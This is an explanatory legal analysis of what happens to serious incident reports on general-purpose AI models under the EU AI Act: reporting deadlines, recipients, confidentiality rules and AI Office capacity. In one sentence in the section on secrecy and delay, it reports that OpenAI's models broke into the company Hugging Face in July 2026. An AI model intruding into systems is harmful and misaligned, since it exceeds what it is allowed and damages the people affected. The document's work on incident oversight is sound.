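# What happens to serious incident reports on general-purpose AI after they reach the EU AI Office

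## The incident report and the bodies that might receive it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which supervises those models. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no separate legal existence. The definitions on the Commission's *Article 3* page treat every reference in the Act to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

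The AI Office supervises models, but the harm may be in a Polish hospital or on a Portuguese power grid, where other authorities are responsible for protecting people. National AI authorities, cybersecurity response teams and civil protection services might all want to see the report. Whether they get it depends on several laws written at different times for different purposes, and those that do get it may not be able to do anything useful with it.

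### Systemic-risk models and their providers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The Act distinguishes the model from the AI system, which is the product built around it, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a tool for screening job applicants.

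A general-purpose model that carries what the Act calls systemic risk is a systemic-risk model. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market.

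Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), unless its provider shows otherwise. In a July 2025 statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's rules of practice for these models gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. They wrote that they had drafted the rules, which include the reporting rules below, for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to adjust it.

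### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- (a) a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

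The definition is broad in some places and narrow in others. The word "indirectly" covers cases where the model was one of several causes, such as when a criminal used it to write the software for an attack. Point (c) has no severity threshold, so, read literally, it covers a single act of unlawful discrimination by an AI system. Point (b) requires disruption that is both serious and irreversible, so a blackout that engineers reverse within hours may fall outside it, though it could still qualify under another point if a patient died.

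A cyberattack is not itself one of the four harms in the definition, so a break-in counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of them. The definition also concerns an AI *system*, while the duty to report falls on the provider of a *model*. A provider may know its model well but know very little about the product in which another company has installed it.

### What the provider must send, and when

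The duty itself is one clause, paragraph 1(c) of the EU AI Act's *Article 55*. Providers of systemic-risk models must keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". They must do so "without undue delay". The clause contains no deadline in days and no list of contents. (Whether it reaches models that a company has not yet released became a live question with the incidents of 2026.)

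The detail comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet their duties. Providers that don't sign it must show that they comply in some other adequate way. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it noted in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, so signing does not in itself establish compliance. A provider that misses one of the Code's deadlines has therefore not automatically broken the Act, but it will have trouble arguing that it reported without undue delay.

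Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents. Its Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information, which the provider gives to the best of its knowledge:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximation;
2. the harm, and the victim or group that suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the material that documents the model's involvement;
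6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response;
7. what the provider recommends that the AI Office and, as applicable, national competent authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the outputs of the model that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone circumvented;
9. any connected patterns from the provider's monitoring of the model after release, such as data on near misses.

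A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, does not trigger its own report. Under this commitment, near misses reach the AI Office only as background to an incident that did cause harm.

The first report has to contain items 1 to 7, and its deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
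| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, breach of EU fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The provider only needs to think it reasonably likely that the model caused the incident. The Code also allows delay in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

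While an incident remains unresolved, the provider sends an updated report at least every four weeks. A final report with all nine items is due no later than 60 days after resolution. Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that its model played a part in the permanent loss of a regional grid's control system. The first report is due by 3 March and the first update by 31 March. If the provider resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. An incident is resolved when the provider has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The provider initially judges this itself, so it has some control over when the 60 days begin.

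Some smaller rules affect how much a report contains. The level of detail should fit the severity of the incident. The provider must record which items it does not yet have, may make redactions required by other EU law, and may cover several similar incidents in one report. It keeps its documentation for at least five years. According to the Code's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise waiting.

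The table's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart in Article 73 of the Act, which sets the same periods as the table's other three lines but for high-risk AI systems, or in the four harms of Article 3(49). Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, but has not yet used them. On a strict reading, this is not a serious incident, because nobody has died and no infrastructure has failed. The Code's glossary supports that reading, because it says the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation of the Code's terms. However, the Code expressly lists exfiltration of weights as a trigger for a first report, and the theft of an asset that was very expensive to build is arguably serious harm to property. The reading that treats the theft as a serious incident looks stronger for companies that have signed the Code, but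 the question is open for those that have not.

None of these periods suits an emergency. A signatory can comply with the Code and still report a cyberattack five days after learning that its model was involved, when the attack may well be over. The Act requires providers to report without undue delay, which could require a faster report in a severe case, and a provider can always telephone on the first day. But the report the Code describes is better suited to investigating an incident afterwards than to warning of one in progress.

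The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) in Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation. *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, reports the Commission's explanation that the form would make reporting more consistent and transparent. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm act legal, points out that the form lacks the clear field one would expect for showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, given that providers report in stages. An official who opens a single form may not see at once whether the root cause analysis is missing or not yet due.

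### Who has to tell whom

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider to report serious incidents "to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". If a national authority ought to know about an incident, the provider itself must tell it.

The EU AI Act does not define "as appropriate". Article 55 does not specify when a national authority should receive a report, or how to choose among the authorities of the 27 Member States. Under Article 73, by contrast, providers of high-risk systems report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. The Code uses "as applicable", which may be narrower. "As appropriate" calls for a judgement about who would benefit from knowing, while "as applicable" could mean that the provider reports nationally only where some other rule already points to a national authority, for example because the model is part of a high-risk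 system. A cautious company would follow the wording of the Act, which is binding, but a company that prefers to deal with one regulator could argue that reporting to the AI Office is enough.

The Commission has done more to explain the parallel duty of providers of high-risk systems to report to national authorities. In September 2025 it opened a consultation on how they should do so, announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The European Commission (2025) explicitly excluded the Article 55 duty from the draft guidance.

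The provider's judgement would matter much less if the AI Office were legally required to pass each report it receives on to another authority. Article 55 contains no such requirement. Neither do Articles 70 to 101, the natural place to look for one, which cover national authorities, incident reporting, market surveillance, confidentiality, the supervision of general-purpose models and fines. Their original text is in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy in a public archive of AI laws. The amendments of July 2026 did not add such a requirement for Article 55 reports.

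The same articles do contain several duties to share information. Under Article 73, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. A national authority that learns of a fundamental rights incident must inform the national bodies that protect those rights. If a national authority cannot complete its investigation of a high-risk system without information about a model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office must supply the information within 30 days. The AI Office must also inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the Member States meet, of formal measures against model providers, but this duty does not cover incident reports that lead to no such measures.

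The closest thing to a forwarding duty is new. Since July 2026, the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Where such a system is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which must "promptly transmit" the relevant information to the national market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. That may not be the country where people were harmed. For now, the duty applies to few incidents, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply only in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

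The new forwarding rule probably doesn't show that the EU's legislators chose to leave such a duty out of Article 55. It makes up for the loss of reports that national authorities would otherwise have received directly, and legislators concerned with that loss had no particular reason to think about model incidents. Whatever the legislators intended, the AI Office has no duty under these provisions to pass on an Article 55 report, though it may still be free to do so within the Act's confidentiality rules.

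### The possible recipients

Article 3(48) limits the term "national competent authority" to notifying authorities and market surveillance authorities. Every Member State must have at least one of each. For AI systems that EU institutions use, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes their place. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems, and has little use for an incident report. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market and can order corrections or withdrawal. One market surveillance authority in each country is its single point of contact for the Act.

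ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports and coordinates the Member States in dealing with cyber threats. It is an EU body, so it cannot be a national competent authority. Article 55 does not direct providers to report to ENISA, even when the incident is a cyberattack.

Computer security incident response teams, or CSIRTs, are national teams that receive reports of cyber incidents and help the victims. They receive these reports mainly under a different law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity in critical sectors. The AI Act's definition leaves them out too. But Member States choose which bodies to designate, and a country could make its cybersecurity agency a market surveillance authority. The agency could then properly receive reports in that role, and its response team might hear of the incident from colleagues.

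Some of the harms in Article 3(49) have nothing to do with computer security. If a model helped someone make a toxin, or gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, public health agencies, civil protection services and the police would have the relevant skills. The EU has arrangements for coordinating such bodies in a crisis. Handling emergencies does not by itself make any of these bodies a national competent authority under the AI Act.

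Finally, the AI Office is part of the Commission, so in law the Commission has the report as soon as the AI Office does. The Commission also has exclusive power to supervise and enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. But officials in its departments for health, civil protection and other policies do not necessarily see what the AI Office receives.

### Power to order and ability to stop

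A body can be the right recipient of an incident report for two different reasons, which are easily confused. It may have the power to order, meaning legal authority to require someone to act, backed by a penalty. Or it may have the ability to stop, meaning practical control over the thing that does the damage. If a pipe bursts in a block of flats, the city's housing inspector can order the landlord to repair it and have the landlord fined for refusing, but has no key to the cellar. A ground-floor tenant with no authority over anyone can close the stopcock in a minute.

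With AI models, the legal power to order action and the practical ability to take it usually belong to different bodies. Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under Article 101 it can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the provider, not the Commission, runs the servers, and it can block a user's account or take the model offline without waiting for anyone's decision. A hospital under attack can also disconnect its own network, whatever the provider does.

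Sometimes the provider also loses the ability to end the harm. If an intruder has copied the weights and runs the model on rented machines in another country, the Commission can still order the provider to withdraw the model, but the copy will keep running even if the provider complies within the hour. The company that rents out the machines and the operators of the networks under attack are then the ones who can end the harm, and Article 55 does not require anyone to send them the report.

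## What the AI Office does with a report and what it may share

A provider has to send its incident report through EU SEND, a Commission platform that protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of what providers send. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list the report with more routine paperwork, such as notifications that a model poses systemic risk. The instructions cover only documents for the AI Office and include no equivalent channel for national authorities, so a provider that wants to tell one has to find the right office and a secure way to reach it.

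The Office can also learn of an incident from people other than the provider. Measure 9.1 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to tell users, and companies that build on their models, about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the Office. The Office has a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers and a separate channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report alleged infringements by its provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels matter most when a provider does not report an incident or does not have to yet. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

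### No published procedure

The Commission does not appear to have published any procedure for triaging, acknowledging or forwarding reports. Its September 2025 draft guidance on incident reporting covers only high-risk AI systems, as the law firm Freshfields also pointed out. The Office may well have an internal procedure, and there are good reasons not to tell attackers how quickly it reacts. But without a published procedure, a hospital or grid operator can't know whether it would receive a warning.

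Other things that reach the Office do have time limits. The limits below come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the rules for a panel of outside experts called the Scientific Panel, and from the amended AI Act, as published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) with the July 2026 changes marked.

| What reaches the AI Office | Time limit for the Office |
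|---|---|
| An alert from the Scientific Panel about a model | Two weeks to process it |
| A market surveillance authority's request for the Panel's help | Two weeks to process it |
| A market surveillance authority's request for information about a model, which it needs to finish investigating a high-risk system | 30 days to supply it |
| A market surveillance authority's request to look into a company whose AI system the Office supervises | Four months to say whether it will act |
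| An incident report under Article 55 | None |

Two weeks would be far too slow in an emergency, but it at least obliges the Office to respond.

How urgent a report is when it arrives depends on whether the harm is still going on and who could stop it. The Code's deadlines, which run from two days for critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, are a poor guide to urgency on their own because they depend on the kind of harm. A report of a single death whose cause the provider has already fixed is grave, but it can probably wait over a weekend. A report that a chatbot is still recommending a dangerous dose of a common medicine needs attention at once, even though the Code gives the provider 15 days to send it if nobody has died. A missing end date in item 1 is therefore worth noticing, as is an item 6 in which the provider describes no action so far.

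### The provider's advice to authorities

Item 7 of Measure 9.2 is the most useful part of a report for deciding who else should see it. In this item, the provider recommends actions for the AI Office and national authorities, and it is usually clear from the recommended action who has to take it. Items 1 to 5 describe the incident and the model's part in it, and item 6 covers the provider's own response.

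Suppose a provider finds that criminals used its model to break into water utilities through a flaw in one brand of remote-access software. The provider has closed the criminals' accounts, but they still have access to the utilities' systems. If the report only describes the incident, an official in Brussels has to work out who needs to know. If the provider also recommends that Spanish and Italian utilities disconnect the software until the vendor has a patch, even an official with no experience of water utilities can see that the response teams in those two countries need a call.

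The advice also comes in the first report, whereas the root cause analysis may not arrive until the final one. And the provider can often see things in its own logs that no authority can, such as which targets a user asked the model about.

Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory reports what it recommends, "if anything", so it can leave item 7 empty without breaking its commitment. The wording covers only recommendations to the AI Office and national competent authorities. A lawyer filling in the form might therefore not think to recommend that the Office alert a response team or a health agency, although the provider is free to do so. A provider worried about its reputation may also prefer that nobody else get involved. The Office doesn't have to follow the provider's advice, and if item 7 is empty in a report of an ongoing incident, it has good reason to telephone the provider.

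### Follow-up questions

A first report may leave a lot unanswered, because the provider only has to give what it knows, but the Office can ask for more. Under Measure 10.1 of the Code, signatories keep detailed descriptions ready for the Office to request, covering the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safety measures and, as far as the provider knows, how it is built into AI systems. After an incident, the description of how the model is built into AI systems may be the most valuable, since it could help show which other products have the same problem.

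The AI Office should receive some follow-up without asking for it. If a serious incident suggests that a model's risks are not acceptable, the signatory must reassess its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages those risks. It must then give the Office unredacted access to any update within five business days of confirming it.

Until 2 August 2026, the Office depended mostly on providers' goodwill for information and access to models. The duty to report had begun a year earlier, but the Commission had no enforcement powers yet and couldn't fine providers that failed to comply with its requests. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, from late July 2026, the Office and its external evaluators had struggled in the preceding months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Without access, staff can't try to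 reproduce what a model did and have to take much of the provider's root cause analysis on trust.

In November 2026 the news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised the request as asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. Anyone deciding whom to warn would need to know the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU, but the Commission was still asking for this information months after the first of the incidents became public.

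### How many people work on this

The published staff numbers for the AI Office differ mainly because they count different things. The largest covers the whole Office, which also works on innovation. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, from 2026, before the enforcement powers began. She put the total at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

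The Next Web's figure of 36 is for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, probably the AI safety unit again. Departures or a different way of counting temporary staff could explain the gap between 36 and "over 40", but neither outlet gives a reason. In August 2026, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined 71 people for two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. If 36 of them work on advanced models, the compliance unit has 35. Incident reports most likely go to one of these two units, though the Commission does not appear to have said which.

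The figure of 38 refers to new posts. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that the Office was expanding by 38 people. Politis reported about 40 additional positions across the two units, which the Commission expected to become available during 2027. These are probably the same posts. If so, the two units would grow from 71 people to about 110, and the "new team" in the July headline was mostly a recruitment plan. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had reported in November 2025 that the Office intended to hire 53 people, partly to run a scheme for testing AI under supervision. It is unclear how many of the 53 have arrived, or whether the 38 are among them.

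For incident reports alone, 71 people may be enough, because the experts who led the drafting of the Code had 5 to 15 providers in mind and serious incidents should be rare. Having the right specialist available in time is harder. A two-day deadline can expire on a Sunday, and a unit of 36 that also evaluates models would struggle to keep both a malware analyst and a power grid specialist on call. The Commission does not appear to have said whether anyone monitors EU SEND outside office hours.

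### Bringing in the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities, could supply some of the missing expertise. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so the Office had no Panel to consult for the first ten months of the reporting duty. The Panel had held its first meeting by early August.

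The Office's simplest option is to ask for help. The Commission can then appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors, choosing them for their expertise and availability. It can also appoint a member to evaluate a model on its behalf. All members sign a declaration of confidentiality, so a biologist, for example, could advise on a report about a toxin.

However, the Panel has no general right to see incident reports. If it needs information from a provider, at least a third of its members (20 people if every seat is filled) must authorise the rapporteur to ask for it. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Office agrees, only the rapporteur and contributors may see what the provider sends, and only for a limited time.

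The Panel can also issue a qualified alert on its own initiative. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows this when the Panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The alert must name the provider's point of contact and give the relevant facts and reasons. At least 31 of the 60 members, a simple majority, must vote for it. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its formal powers or close the alert. If the Office asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until that information arrives, so the decision can take longer.

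When a provider has already reported an incident, an alert gives the Commission no new powers, but unlike the report, it does give the Office a deadline. The Office also has to inform the AI Board, where the Member States meet, before it launches any formal measure in response to an alert. This makes an alert one of the few ways all 27 governments might officially hear about a dangerous model. But collecting 31 votes takes time, and the Panel first has to find out about the incident, possibly from the news if the Office hasn't consulted it.

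As of early December 2026, no qualified alert appears to have become public. This is only weak evidence that the Panel hasn't issued one, because the rules require its opinions and recommendations to be published, apart from confidential material, but do not mention publishing alerts. An alert about a flaw that others could exploit would probably stay confidential anyway.

### What Article 78 protects

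Article 78 of the Act governs what the Office may do with the information in a report. It binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify AI systems and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain so as to protect, in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
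- the effective implementation of the Act, including inspections and investigations;
- public and national security interests;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The duty is to handle information in a way that protects these interests, which does not rule out passing it on. An official who sends a report to another authority bound by the same duty may still be protecting them. Public security can be a reason to withhold information or to share it, since publishing a working method of attack would endanger the public, but holding back a warning might too.

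Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work. They must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. These rules don't prohibit sharing either, but they fit better with sending each recipient only what it needs.

The Commission can clearly exchange confidential information with national competent authorities, because Article 78(3) presupposes that it does. Under that paragraph, the information cannot be disclosed further without first consulting the authority that supplied it and the body using the system, but only if it concerns certain high-risk systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities and disclosure would endanger security. Few reports about general-purpose models are likely to meet both conditions. Article 78(4) is broader, providing that the confidentiality rules do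 not affect the rights or obligations of the Commission, the Member States and "their relevant authorities" to exchange information and disseminate warnings, including across borders.

Article 78(5) sets stricter conditions for sharing with countries outside the EU. The Commission and Member States may exchange confidential information with a foreign regulatory authority where necessary, but only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with its country that guarantees adequate protection. The exchange must also respect international and trade agreements. These conditions matter because many of the leading providers are American. The term "regulatory authorities" may also exclude some natural partners, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but does not regulate them.

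### Whether ENISA or a CSIRT can receive a report

Article 78 mentions neither ENISA nor the CSIRTs, but there is a fairly strong argument that the Office may share a report with CSIRTs. Article 78(4) refers to "relevant authorities" rather than the Act's defined term, "national competent authorities". On any ordinary reading, the national team that deals with cyberattacks is a relevant authority when the incident is a cyberattack.

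ENISA is a harder case because it is an EU agency separate from both the Commission and the Member States. But Article 78(4) preserves the Commission's right to exchange information and doesn't limit who may receive it. ENISA already supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, as Pisonero Hernández reported. If ENISA helps the Office assess an incident, it is arguably "involved in the application" of the Act, and Article 78 would then bind it to confidentiality as well.

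In both cases, Article 78(4) only preserves rights that exist elsewhere, so the Commission still needs a basis for sharing, either in another law or in its general task of supervising models. A provider could also object that it handed over its secrets for AI supervision, not for cybersecurity work. Article 75a(8), which the EU added in July 2026, allows use only for the purposes of the AI Act when the Office has collected the information under Article 75a to supervise AI systems. That restriction does not apply to Article 55 reports, but a cautious official might follow it anyway.

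The most plausible reading is that the Office may, but need not, give ENISA or a CSIRT what they need to deal with a threat. It would have a weaker legal basis for sending them the whole file. The Act is more explicit about sharing secrets with a foreign regulator than with the EU's own cybersecurity agency, perhaps because its drafters took cooperation within the EU for granted.

### Secrecy and delay

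There are good reasons to keep reports inside the AI Office. Item 8 covers the inputs that led to the incident and the safeguards that failed, so a complete report may show readers how to cause the incident again, possibly with other companies' models. It may also contain trade secrets. If the Office sent every report to authorities in 27 countries, a single careless recipient could leak one.

The most important concern is probably whether providers will be candid. The system relies on companies to report bad news about themselves, and a provider that expects its report to circulate widely will ask its lawyers to cut it to the minimum. The Office can remove secrets from a report before sharing it, but this won't recover information the provider left out. act legal already doubts that the assurance that a report is no admission of wrongdoing will hold in practice, and wide circulation would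 make that assurance harder to believe.

But the attackers already know how their attack works, so withholding the details from defenders may stop imitators but won't stop the original attack. If a provider reports a cyberattack on the fifth day and the Office takes another week to settle what it may share, the intruders will have had 12 days before the Office shares anything. Sometimes secrecy also protects little because a company has already disclosed the incident. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

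A summary that left out the secrets would largely address both concerns. A response team needs to know which systems are under attack, how to recognise the intruder and what stops the attack. It rarely needs the model's architecture or the prompts that got past its safeguards. Much of what it needs should be in items 1 to 3, 6 and 7. Article 78 would also be less of an obstacle, because the summary would contain less information to protect and Article 78(4) expressly mentions warnings.

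The Code already uses this method for other documents. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive parts. Commitment 9 doesn't require a shareable version of an incident report. The provider would be best placed to write one, since it knows the facts and which of them are secret. If it did, the Office wouldn't have to spend days working out what counts as a trade secret.

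The Office shares some information about incidents in general terms. Uuk reported that on 16 November 2026 it presented a review of technological developments, including incidents, to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which has members from companies and civil society. Such a review may help people prepare for future incidents, but it comes too late to help the victims of a current one.

Defenders sometimes need the confidential details themselves, not just a summary. If a model has found an unknown flaw in widely used software, nobody can protect its users without knowing which product is affected and roughly where the flaw is. If one prompt defeats the safeguards of several companies' models, those companies need the prompt. In such cases the Office would have to give the full details to the few people who can use them, over a secure channel and within hours.

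## National AI authorities: how a report reaches them and what they can do

Article 55 directs incident reports only to the AI Office and national competent authorities. In practice, these national authorities are the market surveillance authorities. They can learn of an incident when the provider reports to them directly, when the AI Office shares information, or when they ask for it.

Anyone with grounds to think that a company has infringed the Act can also complain to the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A patient's family might complain weeks before a provider's report arrives, but they would probably know only the app's name, not which model it uses.

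### Who decides whether a national report is appropriate

The provider first decides whether to send a report to a national authority as well as the AI Office. Only the Commission can enforce a different view, because Article 88(1), in AGORA's copy of the Act, gives it exclusive powers over the chapter that contains the Article 55 reporting duty. If a provider reports a death in Vienna to the Commission's AI Office but not to the Austrian authority, that authority can't fine the provider for leaving it out. The authority can complain to the Commission, but the Commission already has the report and may see little reason to make the provider send it to Austria too.

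*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law, which is split among 27 national authorities, some of them short of resources. That is a good reason for one body to impose the fines, but a much weaker reason for only one body to receive incident reports, since telling a second authority about a danger doesn't fragment enforcement.

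The Commission could settle the question by publishing guidance. So far it has only repeated the words "as appropriate", without explaining them, in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the September 2025 consultation text on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the final version had still not appeared after the July 2026 amendments.

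A provider that wants to choose the right country can apply a rule from elsewhere in the regime, but those rules point to different countries. Suppose an American provider has its legal representative in Ireland, a German insurer runs a health chatbot built on the provider's model, and a customer takes a dangerous dose while on holiday in Austria.

- Article 73, on high-risk systems, uses the country where the incident occurred, which is Austria.
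- The Commission's draft guidance adds that if the provider doesn't know the location, the place of business of the company using the system counts. That is Germany.
- The July 2026 rule on forwarding reports, which covers some systems built by the model's own provider, uses the country of the provider or its representative. That would be Ireland.

The German authority is the most useful one to tell here, because it supervises the insurer and may be able to order it to correct the chatbot. The Austrian authority has an interest in finding other victims, while the Irish authority can do little to correct the chatbot or find victims. A sensible reading of "as appropriate" would therefore have the provider tell any authority that can do something the AI Office can't. The provider may also tell all three.

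### High-risk systems and the duty to tell Brussels

For high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, the report goes to the national authority first. *Article 73* of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives that authority seven days to take appropriate measures under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. These are the measures for products that present a serious risk, and they include withdrawal or recall if nothing less would remove the danger.

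The authority must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted, and this duty leaves it no room to judge what is "appropriate". The AI Office has no matching duty to pass reports about models to national authorities.

Even under this stricter procedure, the authority's seven days may end 22 days after the provider learned of the incident, because the provider has up to 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. For critical infrastructure, the maximum is nine days. The company using the system should report sooner, because it must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. In the European Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the company takes over the provider's duties.

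Article 73 also protects evidence. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 55 has no such rule for models. A provider that retrains or replaces its model on the first day may end the harm but also make the incident impossible to reproduce.

The duty has large exceptions. Where a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. In its draft, the Commission applies this exception to digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. Under this reading, the AI authority would not receive a report about an AI system that wrecked a substation, but it would receive one about a system that systematically cut power to low-income areas. The Commission's reading seems too broad, because the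 exception in the Act depends on whether the provider has an equivalent duty, and a software company that sells to a grid operator may have none.

### When Article 73 starts to matter

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it does not yet require any reports. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and until they apply, no system falls under the reporting duty.

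In practice, the reporting duty therefore applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives the same dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

Reports will probably increase slowly after that. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems placed on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly. According to the amendment's recitals, a company may even keep selling new units of the same type and model. So a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside Article 73 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

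Until December 2027, Article 55 is in practice the only article of the Act that requires serious incident reports, and national authorities are not the main recipients of those reports. They will spend the first 16 months of their general enforcement role without the steady flow of reports that legislators intended them to receive.

### What the AI Office has to tell national authorities

The July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office several duties to inform national authorities, but these duties concern AI systems that the Office supervises, not models.

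| Event | Who must tell whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident with a high-risk system under national supervision | The national authority tells the Commission | Immediately |
| Serious incident with a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises | The Office tells the authority in the country of the provider or its representative | Promptly |
| The Office requests information from a company about such a system | The Office sends a copy to the authority in the country of the company or its representative | No time limit |
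| The Office plans to inspect such a company | The Office tells the same authority | Before the inspection |
| The Office plans to restrict, withdraw or recall such a system | The Office tells the authority for the market affected | Before the decision, without undue delay |
| Serious incident with a model, reported under Article 55 | The Office has no duty to tell a national authority | None |

Most of these notices go to the country where the company has its European headquarters. For many American technology companies that is Ireland, so the Irish authorities would receive a large share of the notices, even when the victims are in another country, such as Greece.

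If the AI Office appoints outside experts to help it monitor a system, it must share the resulting information with "the relevant competent authorities of the Member States", not just the one in the company's home country. A model usually causes harm through a product. If that product was the provider's own chatbot, the Office could investigate it as a system, and national authorities would then learn at least part of what the investigation found, though probably well after the emergency.

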